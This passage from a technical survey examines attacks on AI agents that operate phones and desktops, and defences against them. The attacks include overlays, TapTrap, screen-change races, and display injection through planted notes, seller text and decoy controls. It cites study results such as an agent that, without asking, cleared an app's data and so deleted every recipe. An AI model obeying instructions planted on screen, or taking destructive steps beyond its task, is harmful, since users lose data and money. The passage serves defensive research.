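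Zhang and colleagues propose untested countermeasures for most of these attacks. They prefer streaming the screenshot straight to the computer, as MobA does, to saving it as a file. This is probably the most useful change for the agents that save files, and it would protect the first screenshot as well as any later check.

Their alternative is to take several screenshots in quick succession and see whether they agree. This looks much weaker, because the hostile app in their tests checked for new files every 5 to 10 milliseconds and might well alter every screenshot in the same way.

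They suggest increasing the contrast of faint text before the model sees the image, which they describe as partial protection. They have no full software solution for text behind rounded corners, although an agent can blank out those areas. The agent can protect typed text from interception by addressing its broadcasts to one specific app or by requiring a permission that other developers' apps can't obtain. It can prevent command injection by passing text to the computer's programs as data that the computer never runs as a command.

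Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting access to shared memory and deleting temporary files to keep typed text from being intercepted through accessibility events. But neither measure would stop a hostile accessibility service from receiving those events.

### Checking the picture and the agent's reasons

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a different two-channel check for desktop agents, one that doesn't use the view tree. One channel examines the picture around the click, and the other examines the model's written reason for clicking. The title refers to an agent that misperceives the screen and so uses its authority on the wrong object.

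A demonstration of the problem used a security dashboard, where compromised agent software swapped the pictures of two buttons. A model trying to acknowledge an alert would then click the button that resets credentials. No model was run in the demonstration; the click was placed where the false picture would have led a model to click.

Their check runs outside the agent, after it proposes a click:

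1. Cut out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click point.
2. Convert the square into a list of numbers that represents its appearance, and compare it with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons.
3. Do the same with the agent's reason, using stored descriptions of permitted and restricted actions.
4. Block the click if the closest example in either channel is a restricted one.

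In other words, each channel blocks the click if

highest similarity to a restricted example > highest similarity to a permitted example

| Test | Wrong or harmful cases blocked | Correct or harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clicks in 26 professional programs | 87.4% of 780 | 11.2% of 260 |
| Scenarios from a desktop safety benchmark | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Plain grey buttons with different stated reasons | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
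| Real reasons, some replaced with dangerous ones | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

In the first test, the picture alone blocked 83.1% of wrong clicks, and adding the text channel as a further veto raised this to 87.4% without more false aborts. The combination had an F1 score of 0.915. F1 combines the share of wrong clicks that a check blocks with the share of its blocks that are justified, so it depends heavily on how common wrong clicks are. Here they made up three quarters of the test. If only 1% of clicks were wrong, the same error rates would make only about 7% of the blocks justified:

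(0.01 × 0.874) / (0.01 × 0.874 + 0.99 × 0.112) ≈ 0.07

At 11.2% per click, false aborts would also interrupt about 91% of tasks with 20 independent clicks.

The perfect score on grey buttons depends on the agent giving unusually frank reasons for its clicks, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server" in one of the harmful examples. An agent that has mistaken a forged Send button for the real one would write that it is sending the user's message. The picture channel wouldn't help either, because it blocked none of the harmful clicks on plain buttons. On a phone, checking which app owns the button would be a much better defence against this forgery.

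Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the safety-benchmark results. Only one of the seven blocked scenarios involved a mismatch between what the agent intended and what it clicked. The check blocked the other six because the button itself looked dangerous.

The stored examples also need maintenance, and adding more can make the check worse. When Liu and colleagues increased the text descriptions from 20 to 40, the check blocked three of the six harmless scenarios instead of two. In another test, descriptions from a different domain made it block every harmless instruction. A phone agent would need examples for many apps, and someone would have to update them when those apps change their design.

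The check took about 14 milliseconds per click, but that was on a data-centre graphics processor. It also needs an authentic screenshot. If the compromised software supplies the swapped picture, the square around the click shows the harmless button, and the picture channel approves the click. So the check must capture the screen itself, in a way that the agent's software can't alter.

### Honest disagreement

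Many apps would fail a strict comparison even when no attacker is involved. In the AndroidControl dataset, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 62.75% of tappable graphics with no text of their own had a description. Among those that people touched during tasks, the share was 69.96%, so an agent that stopped whenever a description was missing would stop at about three in ten taps on such graphics. About 2% of all descriptions in the dataset were uninformative, such as "button" or a bare number.

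Sometimes a visible element has no node in the view tree at all. *Towards Automated Accessibility Report Generation for Mobile Apps* (2023) cites an earlier study in which 59% of app screens had at least one visible element with no match in the view hierarchy, and 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. That study covered iPhone apps, so the figures are only a rough guide to Android.

Web content and custom-drawn screens cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on an accessibility-based system for computer-using agents, mentions custom controls that appear in the tree only as large containers. If a game's only node covers a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, a button the size of the Send button in the invented example has an IoU of less than 0.01 with that node. The overlap test will fail for every button in the game.

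Elements can also overlap or share a name in apps that aren't designed to deceive. Common accessibility faults listed in *Accessible or Not?* (2022) include several clickable items at the same location and several items with the same spoken text. The best match may then be the wrong node, or there may be no single best match.

It therefore makes sense to treat missing information differently from a contradiction. If the screenshot shows a paper aeroplane and the node has no description, the agent can still compare the node's position, type and owning app. If these match, it could go ahead with actions that are easy to undo and ask the user before a payment or deletion. If the node's text is "Delete" or its owner is the torch app, the agent should always stop. An attacker can leave a forged icon unlabelled to benefit from the more lenient rule, but the icon will still have the wrong owner.

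The tree and the screenshot sometimes disagree because the agent captures them at slightly different moments. The agent can read the tree before and after taking the screenshot, and use the screenshot only if the relevant nodes are the same both times. This won't work well on a screen that keeps changing.

Software can also use the screenshot to fill gaps in the tree. *Screen Recognition* (2021) describes a method that infers the size, position, type, content and state of missing elements from pixels, originally to help people who use screen readers. An agent can use the inferred tree to understand an unlabelled screen, but not to check the screenshot, because a forged button in the screenshot would also appear in the inferred tree.

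## Enforcing the check in the operating system

An agent that checks the screen before tapping sends separate commands to read the screen and to tap. The screen can change between them, however fast the agent is. Jiang and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.13 seconds in a browser but couldn't remove it. The browser reports changes with a slight delay, so a change may already have happened while the monitor's record is still empty. The page's scripts also keep running while the click travels to the browser as ordinary input.

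Only the component that delivers the tap can close the gap between the comparison and the delivery, because it controls what happens in between. Operating systems already close a similar gap for files. A program can ask the system to create a file only if no file of that name exists, and the system checks and creates in a single operation, so an attacker can't add a file between the two steps.

### Two designs for browsers

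Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to give browsers a similar operation, but they built neither.

One option is for the agent to submit the click with a precondition, such as the target element's identity, its bounding box, or a digest of its attributes (a short code that changes if the attributes change). The browser clicks only if the precondition still holds. Otherwise it returns an error explaining what went wrong, and the agent looks at the page again.

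The other is a brief freeze, during which the browser suspends changes in a small region around the target, including new overlays and style changes that affect the layout, while the rest of the page stays usable. The agent has to check the region after the freeze begins and click before it ends. If it checked before the freeze, an attacker could change the region between the two, and the freeze would preserve that change.

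A freeze is more flexible than a precondition because the agent can run any check on the frozen region, including a screenshot comparison. But it also lets the agent delay updates to part of the screen, perhaps including a warning that the user ought to see. The freeze would have to be very short, since ten seconds of waiting for a model's output would disrupt most pages. A precondition doesn't delay screen updates, so it seems the safer design to build first.

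Neither design helps with changes that haven't reached the page. If an airline raises a ticket price on its server but the page still shows the old one, the precondition holds and the agent buys at the new price.

### A sketch for Android

Android's documentation describes no tap with a precondition, so the following is only a sketch of how one might work. For the Send button in the invented chat app, the agent's command could look like this:

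```
tapIf(
  point   = (984, 2148)
  window  = the chat window the agent captured
  owner   = com.example.chat, with its signing certificate
  node    = com.example.chat:id/send_button
  bounds  = left 912, top 2088, right 1056, bottom 2208
  digest  = code computed from the node's type, text and state
)
```

Android would have to split the comparison in two, because the system decides which window receives a tap and the app decides which element inside that window responds.

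1. The system finds the window that would receive a tap at this point. If the window or its owner differs from the precondition, the system delivers nothing and returns an error.
2. Otherwise, it sends the tap to that window along with the rest of the precondition.
3. Android's interface code inside the app finds the element at the point and compares its identifier, bounds and digest with the precondition. If anything differs, it drops the tap and reports the difference.
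4. If everything matches, it runs the button's click handler before it processes any other change to the interface.

A hostile window that appears after step 1 is too late to receive the tap, which is already on its way to the chat app. Step 4 is feasible because Android apps normally change their interface on a single thread, one change at a time. However, a tap consists of a press and a release, and the button responds to the release, so the app would have to repeat the comparison when the release arrives.

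This check would block a tap that would otherwise go to an overlay, a pop-up or another app, even if the overlay was already there when the agent captured the screen. It would also block the tap if the button had moved. To click a button that may have moved, the agent could leave out the bounds and request a click on the node itself. Android's node actions already deliver clicks this way, but they don't make the click conditional on the node's text or state.

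An important weakness of the sketch is that steps 3 and 4 run in the process of the app that the agent is operating, where a hostile app can tamper with them. The system could still guarantee which app received the tap, but not what the app did with it. For a game without nodes, the precondition could cover only the window and its owner.

A freeze on Android would instead delay new windows and layout changes around the button while the agent checks and taps. The freeze would need a strict time limit, and probably exceptions for incoming calls and alarms.

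### Protections that Android already has

Android has several defences against tapjacking, in which a hostile app tricks a person into tapping something they didn't mean to. Google's pages describe them in terms of people's taps and hostile apps, so most of the third column below is an inference from how the defences work.

| Protection | Who switches it on | Effect on an agent's taps | What it leaves |
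|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing taps on a covered view | The app's developer, for each view | Should apply to coordinate taps, but not to node actions | Overlays that catch the tap themselves |
| Hiding overlays | The app's developer, for each window, on Android 12 and later | Helps with every kind of tap, because the overlay is gone | Switches to another app |
| Blocking touches that pass through untrusted windows | Nobody; on by default since Android 12 | Should apply to coordinate taps | Overlays that catch the tap, and many translucent ones |
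| Closing sensitive views to general accessibility services | The app's developer, on Android 16 and later | Shuts out agents that run as such services | Taps sent by other routes |

A developer can call `setFilterTouchesWhenObscured` to make an app refuse taps on a covered view. Google recommends this against overlays that cover the touch area and pass the touch on. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019) points out that it doesn't help if the overlay keeps the touch, because the app underneath then receives no touch to refuse. The transparent overlay in Wu and colleagues' tests kept the touch, so the hostile app received the tap.

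Overlays can also mislead without covering the button, for instance by hiding the text that explains what the button does. Google says there are no default protections against this. Developers have to check each touch for a flag that marks the window as partly covered, and discard the touch themselves if the flag is set.

Hiding overlays is more thorough. An app that calls `setHideOverlayWindows(true)` hides other apps' overlays while its window is showing. Guardsquare (2023), a company that sells app protection, calls this Android's definitive feature against malicious overlays. But the developer has to apply it to each window that needs it, and an agent can't turn it on for someone else's app.

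The only protection in the table that needs no action from developers is the blocking of untrusted touches, which Google's *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* lists as enabled for all apps. If a touch would pass through one app's window into another app, Android blocks it. However, Google's *Behavior changes* gives a number of exceptions. Android lets touches through fully transparent windows, and through overlays whose combined opacity is at most 0.8. For two overlays with opacities a and b, the combined opacity is

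1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two overlays with an opacity of 0.5 each have a combined opacity of 0.75, so Android lets the touch through. A third at the same opacity would raise the total to 0.875, and Android would block the touch.

The rule broke several legitimate overlay apps. Rufino's *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* changed Android to lower the opacity of such overlays to the permitted maximum, so the touch gets through and the app underneath stays faintly visible. This is a reasonable compromise for people, who may notice the text showing through, but it leaves a risk for an agent. An overlay at 80% opacity can still put a false label over a real button, and the agent's tap will reach the button.

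### Closing views to accessibility services

Android 16 lets developers mark a view as sensitive with the `accessibilityDataSensitive` flag. According to Google, an accessibility service can then read or interact with the view only if the service declares itself a tool for people with disabilities. Google Play rejects apps that make this declaration falsely. The flag is meant to stop malware from stealing passwords and injecting touches, so it should also block a hostile service's fake taps.

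But the setting also blocks legitimate agents that run as general accessibility services. Views that refuse taps when covered now count as sensitive automatically, and Google recommends the setting for login pages, payment flows and any view with personal or financial data. An agent that relies on element binding will therefore find nodes missing on the screens where a wrong tap could do the most harm. If it falls back on a screenshot and a coordinate tap sent by some other route, it loses its best protection on those screens. Handing them to the user would be safer.

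Android 17 goes further for users who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode with stricter security settings. According to Security Affairs' *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services*, this mode lets only verified accessibility tools use the accessibility functions. An agent installed as an ordinary app would lose access to both the view tree and node actions.

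### TapTrap

A hostile app can also misdirect taps without an overlay or any permissions. Beer, Squarcina and colleagues showed in *TapTrap* (2025) that it can abuse the animations that play when one screen replaces another. The hostile app opens a second app but keeps it transparent. According to TU Wien, where most of the team works, the second app is then in the foreground and receives taps, although the user can't see it. In the university's example, someone playing a game of tapping bugs is really operating a browser. Beer and colleagues found that the attack could bypass Android's permission system and wipe a phone without the user's approval.

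Hiding overlays doesn't help here, because the invisible window belongs to the genuine app that the attacker wants the user to operate.

Beer and colleagues studied human users, who watch the screen as they tap, so the attacker has to hide the switch from them. Most agents don't see the screen between the capture and the tap, which is why Qian and colleagues' hostile app could switch openly. The transparency would help an attacker against an agent that compares a second screenshot with the first, since both would show the game. A check of the foreground app should still reveal the switch.

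Google appears to have fixed the flaw in December 2025. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists two vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-48621 and CVE-2025-48639, with patches for Android 13 to 16. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48621*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, attributes the first to an insecure default in the code for screen transitions and says it could enable tapjacking. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* links to the same patches. The description of the first vulnerability closely matches TapTrap but doesn't name it, so the connection is an inference.

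By March 2026, Google had withdrawn seven other fixes from that bulletin, mostly because they were incomplete, but it had kept these two. Phones with a security patch level of 2025-12-01 or later should therefore have them. Phones with an earlier patch level that no longer receive updates will stay exposed.

More flaws of this kind are likely. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48634* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another tapjacking flaw, this time in Android's window management code. A missing permission check caused the flaw, which affected Android 14 to 16. A tap with a precondition would depend on the same code, so a bug there could undermine it too.

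### A separate display for the agent

The assistants that Google and phone makers preload can avoid many of these attacks by working on a separate screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework that runs apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant needs a privileged permission that ordinary apps can't get. It requests a session for up to six apps, and Android prompts the user to approve them. The assistant then captures screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text. It can also hand the app over to the user.

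utzcoz (2026), who analyzed the published source code, identifies this framework as the one behind Gemini's screen automation on the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10. Android Developers still calls Computer Control an upcoming API. Google also keeps the choice of apps narrow. Android Developers Blog (2026) describes a curated selection for food delivery, groceries and rides, which probably keeps out most hostile apps by itself.

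The virtual display should prevent several attacks by bystander apps. An overlay that a torch app draws on the main screen doesn't cover an app on another display. According to utzcoz, focus-stealing and animations are off on the virtual display, and turning off animations should also stop TapTrap there. In the strict mode utzcoz describes, only the target apps can open on the display, so a hostile app couldn't open the phone's settings there. An older mode allows every app except the one that handles permissions, and action rebinding might still work.

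No published work appears to test these attacks against Computer Control. The isolation also offers little protection if a target app is hostile or if a genuine one moves its own buttons.

aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control* shows that an assistant can read the virtual display's accessibility tree but still taps by coordinates. The command, `tap(x, y)`, includes no node, expected owner or precondition, so an advert that loads late can still receive a tap meant for the order button. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that Google processes the virtual screen in the cloud, so for Gemini the delay between observing the screen and tapping also includes a trip to a data centre.

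The framework signals the assistant when the screen has probably settled. In the code that utzcoz examined, it waits two to three seconds before signaling, depending on the type of input. This helps the assistant avoid capturing a half-loaded page, but the screen can still change after the capture.

Computer Control would be a good place to add a precondition, because the assistant's taps already pass through a system component. Google could check the window and its owner there without asking app developers to change anything.

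Employers get stronger control over the new automation framework. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says that it doesn't work inside work profiles and that administrators can turn it off on phones their company fully manages.

### Official checks before sensitive actions

Google describes two situations in which Gemini may stop for the user. Gemini may ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. It also "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message or changes details such as a delivery address. When 9to5Google had Gemini order a chicken sandwich on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, Gemini asked the user to take control at checkout.

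Handing the final tap to the user is safer than asking for confirmation in the chat, because the user sees the current screen and taps it directly. After a chat confirmation, the agent still has to carry out the action, and the screen may have changed by then.

Google doesn't promise that either stop will always work. It warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission and that its safeguards don't protect against every risk. Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection and holds the user responsible for what Gemini does. This is hard to reconcile with a feature that works in the background while the user does something else. Google's help page also doesn't mention a fresh check of the target before each tap.

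Google gives stricter advice to developers who build their own AI features. Its *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* tells them never to let a model start a sensitive action without the user's consent. Its *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* adds that the server behind an app should validate every request itself and not rely on the model to decide what is allowed.

### Functions in place of taps

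The most complete way to avoid misdirected taps is not to tap. AppFunctions make this possible in apps that offer them. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a task app with this function, shortened here:

```
createTask(title, dueDateTime, location)
```

The agent sets a reminder through a call that takes a title, a time and a place. An overlay can't intercept the call, and the call doesn't depend on which app is in front or where its buttons are.

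According to aospbooks' account of the code, Android confirms the calling app's identity before passing on a call and checks that the app has permission to execute functions, is on a list of approved agents, and has been granted access to the target app by the user or the system. The target app also receives the calling app's identity and signer. Android logs the agent, the target app and the time. According to utzcoz, it keeps this log for seven days.

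The agent still has to trust the developer, who writes the description from which the model chooses a function, because nothing guarantees that the function matches its description. The model can still pick the wrong function or fill in the wrong recipient. The request identifies the target app by its package name, so to guard against a forged app, such as the clones in Wu and colleagues' package name test, the agent should also check the app's signing certificate.

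Functions don't solve the problem of stale information by themselves either. One of Google's examples is a notes app with a function for editing:

```
editNote(noteId, title, content)
```

The note's ID points to the same note even if the list changes order. But if the user corrects the note on another device after the agent has read it, the agent overwrites the correction with its own version, because the function has no parameter for the version that the agent saw.

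A developer can add such a parameter, and the function then becomes an action with a precondition. The same approach would solve the ticket problem from Jiang and colleagues' tests, where agents bought after the price had passed their limit. An airline could offer a function like this invented one:

```
buyTicket(flight, maxPrice = 600)
```

If the airline's server compares the price with the limit as part of the purchase, the price can't change between the check and the sale. A precondition on the tap can't guarantee this, because it only covers what is on the phone.

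Google so far limits AppFunctions to a small number of apps and agents while it evaluates the quality. AppFunctions requires Android 16, and in May 2026 its integration with Gemini was still a private preview for trusted testers.

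## Misleading text and instructions shown on the screen

Display injection uses text on the screen to lead the agent to choose the wrong control. This can happen even if Android delivers every tap to the control the agent chose. The attack changes the agent's decision but does not alter the control itself, so the checks described so far have little to detect.

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, defines environmental injection as an attack that plants malicious content where the agent will come across it in normal use, for example in an email. The attacker does not change the user's request or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The benchmark sorts these attacks by what carries the text, because carriers differ in how credible they look and in what an agent is likely to do next.

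### A note that leads to a genuine Delete button

Suppose a user shares a packing list with friends in a notes app and asks the agent to add "passport" to it. Someone with access has added a line saying that this copy is out of date and that readers should delete it. When the agent opens the list, the model follows that instruction and chooses the Delete button in the toolbar.

The agent then runs its checks:

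| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Element binding | Exactly one node matches the Delete button, the notes app owns it, and nothing covers it |
| Screen validation | The screen is the same as at capture, including the misleading line |
| Comparison of view tree and screenshot | Both contain a button labelled "Delete" in the same place |
| Tap with a precondition | The window, owner, node and bounds all match |

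Every check passes, and the friends lose their list.

An app switch makes the screen at the tap, S(T_a), differ from the screen at the capture, S(T_o). But the line in the packing list is on both screens, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. The element-binding requirement, Bind(a, s_u) = n, also holds, because n is the node that the agent chose. The tap is wrong only because it doesn't serve the user's request, and no program can work that out from the screen alone. If the user had asked the agent to delete the list, the same tap on the same screen would have been correct.

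### Text from sellers, senders and other outsiders

An early study, *Hijacking JARVIS*, ran seven phone agents on 58 tasks in eight apps and altered the kind of text an outsider could control. Agents followed the misleading text in 28.8% of cases on average when people had written it by hand, often to fit the task. A bare instruction such as "Click here!" misled them in 9.8% of cases. A simple template that combined an instruction with the goal of the task misled them in 24.8%, so an attacker who can guess the task doesn't need much skill.

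The effect also depended on what the text was meant to make the agent do. The human-written texts got agents to end the task early in 43.1% of cases and to click something in 34.9%, but to leave the current screen in only 8.5%.

In one case, an agent had to delete a single recipe from a recipe app and saw a false message that the task was infeasible. It concluded that the app was broken and, without asking the user, opened the phone's settings and cleared all the app's data, which deleted every recipe. The message contained nothing about clearing data, so a filter that looks for dangerous instructions on the screen would probably have missed it.

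The *Hijacking JARVIS* texts stay the same whatever the agent does, and newer models resist them better. Jin and colleagues compared ready-made attacks from that benchmark and GhostEI-Bench with attacks that their tool adapts to the agent. They tested three agents on 83 attack cases in 12 apps. Two of the agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of these also uses a smaller model, UI-Ins-7B, to locate the elements to tap. The third, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, is small enough to run on a phone.

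| Misleading content | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made text | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.9% |
| Adapted text | 81.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Ready-made fake dialog | 2.6% | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| Adapted fake dialog | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

Overall, the adapted attacks succeeded in 85.1% to 86.3% of cases. Resistance to known texts is therefore poor evidence that an agent will resist new ones.

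The adapted attacks assume a well-equipped attacker. The tool could run the agent on the same task up to 15 times and rewrite the text after each failure. Without this refinement, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 28.5%. A real attacker would need a copy of the agent and a good guess at what its users will ask for. That is plausible for a popular assistant and a common task such as ordering food, but less so for an unusual request.

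The overall figures may also be slightly too high. About a third of the attacks aimed to stop the user's task, and for those in text form, any failure of the task counted as a successful attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 54.6% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks meant to leak data or add an unauthorized action don't have this problem, and they succeeded in 85% to 92% of cases.

Those attacks are also hard to notice afterwards. Jin and colleagues took tasks that the agent could normally complete and measured how often it still completed them after a successful attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 68.1% of the time, and the weaker GUI-Owl 46.4%. The user may see that the agent booked a meeting but not that it also forwarded an email to a stranger. A more capable agent makes this worse because it can follow the attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task.

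### A decoy inside the app

Unlike an outsider, an app's developer can also add a control for the agent to tap. *When Agents See Differently*, published in November 2026, tested this by modifying 13 open-source apps. Each app contained a harmless decoy control and text to draw agents towards it, and an attack succeeded if the agent chose the decoy. The text never changed while the app was running, and the attacker didn't know what users would ask for.

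The misleading text was in the view tree for agents that read the tree, and appeared faintly on the screen for agents that read screenshots. In the screenshot version, the decoy was partly hidden behind the front camera. People using the app would hardly notice either version.

The tests covered five agent frameworks, three models and 546 tasks. Some tasks were rewordings of others, and some asked for things the app couldn't do, such as sending a text message from a notes app. In static tests, where the agent received a prepared screen, it chose the decoy as its first action in 77.4% of cases. In running apps, it tapped the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of cases. When agents that read screenshots had a lower rate in running apps, it was usually because they failed to recognize the misleading content.

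The rates on the original tasks in running apps ranged from 33.3% for DroidBot-GPT with Google's Gemma 4 E4B to 98.1% for AutoDroid with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash. None of the three models, which also included GPT-4o, is among the strongest of late 2026, so the average may not apply to the best current agents.

The study varied the reasoning setting for only one agent, AutoDroid with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and more reasoning made the results worse. At the lowest setting, the agent tapped the decoy in 43.3% of the tasks that the app supported. At the highest, it did so in 79.1%. One possible explanation is that a model that reasons for longer returns to the false text several times and treats it as evidence each time.

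The type of claim also affected how often agents were misled. With standard wording, text saying that the app wasn't ready or that the user lacked authorization misled agents in 42.3% of cases on average. Text offering a shortcut did so in 21.4%, and text recommending the decoy as safer or more popular did so in 11.7%. False claims about the state of the app are the hardest for an agent to dismiss, since real apps do ask people to sign in or finish setting up.

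The study also tested whether people would notice the faint text. 186 people answered a questionnaire about a screenshot, and another nine used the app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the text without help, and 37.1% of the questionnaire group couldn't see it even after learning where to look. A user watching the agent is therefore unlikely to understand why it suddenly taps an odd control.

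Element binding doesn't protect against this, because the decoy is a real node. The developer placed it in the app's own window, so it has the right owner. If exactly one node matches the decoy's record and nothing covers it, the binding procedure will work as designed and deliver the click to the decoy.

Comparing the view tree with the screenshot might catch the decoy for tree-reading agents, since it is too small for people to notice easily and the screenshot may show no control that matches its node. The decoy for screenshot-reading agents does appear in the screenshot, so the comparison may miss it. An agent could also refuse to tap controls that are too small for a finger or that lie behind the camera. This should stop the decoys in the study, but the attack also worked in other positions on the screen, and a hostile developer could use a normal-sized control that users have no reason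 to question.

The study doesn't show how much harm such a decoy can do, because its decoys did nothing. A hostile app can already do whatever its own permissions allow, so the attacker would gain most from a decoy that gets the agent to do something the app can't do alone, such as enter a password or grant a permission.

### Warnings, filters and training

*When Agents See Differently* suggests warning the model in its system prompt, training it to resist such attacks, and blurring or shrinking screenshots so that faint text disappears, but it tests none of these defenses. Its logs offer some support for blurring, since small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored the faint text, perhaps because they compress images more. But blurring can hide text that the agent needs, and it doesn't remove misleading text that is plainly visible, such as a line in a packing list.

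Warning an agent about misleading text may not be enough. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on web agents in which conspicuous pop-ups got past common defensive system prompts.

A separate detector can look for suspicious content before the agent acts. *Hijacking JARVIS* tried this with GPT-4o mini. The detector flagged 98.3% of screens with a misleading pop-up window, but only 37.9% of screens where the misleading text looked like an ordinary part of the app. It also flagged 10.3% of clean screens. If these errors were independent, an eight-step task without any attack would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm:

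1 − (1 − 0.103)⁸ ≈ 0.58

*Hijacking JARVIS* also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on screens with misleading text and the correct action for each.

| Training | Correct on clean screens | Correct under attack | Misled under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| Clean screens only | 49.5% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Screens with misleading text | 50.8% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

Training on attacks worked better than training on clean screens, but on-screen text still misled the model about a third of the time. The untrained model was misled least often, probably because it was bad at the tasks and often made mistakes other than the one the attacker wanted. A larger model might learn more from the same examples, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that attackers would then look for texts outside the training data.

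### Turning the request into rules

A different approach checks whether the proposed action fits the user's request and leaves the misleading text in place. Stricter matching of this kind is probably why display injection succeeded in only two of ten attempts against the protected Mobile-Agent-v2, down from ten of ten. *VeriSafe Agent* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar idea in much more detail. Its verifier translates the request into logical rules and tests the agent's actions against them.

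Each rule has the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o

where o is a goal, such as making a reservation, and p₁ to pₙ are conditions that must all be true first. In Lee and colleagues' main example, the user wants a table at restaurant R earlier than 7 PM, and wants the agent to leave things alone if there isn't one. This request becomes three rules:

```
1. RestaurantInfo(name = "R")
   ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true)
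   → Reserve

2. Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = true)
   → Done

3. RestaurantInfo(name = "R")
   ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true)
   → Done
```

The first rule gives the conditions for reserving a table. The other two define the task as finished when the reservation succeeds or when no table is available. A condition counts as false if the app hasn't yet reported the value it depends on, so the agent can't reserve a table before choosing a restaurant.

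The app's developer must first list the kinds of information the rules can refer to, such as the restaurant's name or the reservation time. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 lines of code for each kind. A language model then writes the rules from the request and this list. An ordinary program checks them for errors of form, such as a rule that compares a restaurant's name with a number. A second model translates the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original request. If something is missing or wrong, the first model tries again.

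This order is a major advantage against display injection because the model that writes the rules receives the user's request and the developer's list, but not the screen. A line in a packing list can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the rules the agent has to satisfy.

The separation isn't complete, because the developer also writes a description of each item on the list, and a hostile developer could put misleading text there. Some requests also make text on the screen part of the instruction. If the user asks the agent to do whatever John's latest message says, no one can write the rules until the agent has read the message.

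### Testing an action before it runs

The verifier depends on a software library that developers build into their apps. When the agent taps a button, the following happens:

1. The library intercepts the tap before the button's normal code runs.
2. It reports what the action would change, such as the return date of a flight.
3. The verifier puts the new values into the rules and works out which conditions are true.
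4. If the agent has marked the action as critical and any condition for it is false, the verifier blocks the action and names the missing conditions.
5. If a less important step makes a condition false, the verifier warns the agent but allows the step if the agent repeats it.

The warnings in step 5 are needed because an agent doing a task correctly can pass through states that look wrong. For example, an agent that has to buy three apples may first put one in the basket, then two.

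Lee and colleagues illustrate the process in their conference slides with a flight from Seoul to Hong Kong, leaving on November 4 and returning on November 9. The agent selects November 11 for the return. The verifier rejects that date and returns the one required by the rules, and the agent corrects its selection. The same test should catch misleading text that causes an agent to change the date, quantity or recipient, if the rules include them.

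The packing list is harder to protect because the verifier, as described, would probably let the agent delete it. The user asked the agent to add an item, so the rules would cover the list's name and the new item, but probably not deletion. The agent marks an action as critical only if it is meant to achieve a goal in the rules. Deleting the list isn't one of these goals, so the strict test would never run. If deletion also leaves the values in the rules unchanged, the agent won't receive a warning either.

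The solution is to forbid sensitive actions unless a rule permits them. An action a could go ahead only if

a is not sensitive, or some rule p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o has a as its goal o and all its conditions are true

Under this stricter test, the agent couldn't tap Delete, because no rule has deletion as its goal. The app's developer or Android, not the agent's own model, would have to decide which actions are sensitive. Lee and colleagues didn't test this variant, which would block some useful actions that the user hadn't thought to mention.

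### Accuracy and cost

Lee and colleagues tested the verifier on 300 instructions in 18 apps. The recorded actions matched half of the instructions. The researchers changed a detail in each of the others so that the actions no longer matched, for example by asking for newly released books when the actions led to the top-selling ones.

The verifier judged 94.3% of cases correctly when it wrote each set of rules from scratch, and 98.3% when it had a memory of conditions that had been useful for the same instruction. With this memory, it wrongly rejected 2.7% of the correct cases and missed 0.7% of the wrong ones. That is one miss in 150 wrong cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.7%. A model asked to review each action before it ran was much less accurate. On the hardest tasks, which averaged about 19 steps, it wrongly rejected 60% of the correct cases.

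These results come from favourable conditions. The commercial apps in the test didn't contain the library, so the team labelled their screens by hand, which gave the verifier accurate information about each app. The memory was also filled in advance. More importantly, the wrong cases were mismatched instructions, not attacks. An attacker would look for harmful actions that the rules don't mention, and the 0.7% doesn't measure how often that would work.

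An agent running on GPT-4o completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks alone. It completed 19 with the verifier's feedback, and 23 with the memory as well. Feedback from reviewing models didn't help it complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed alone.

The verifier's cost stays nearly constant regardless of task length, because it uses language models only at the start, to work on the rules. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a task of more than ten steps could cost over $1 and take nearly a minute. Having a model review every step roughly doubled the cost, while the verifier added much less.

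### Wrong rules and false information

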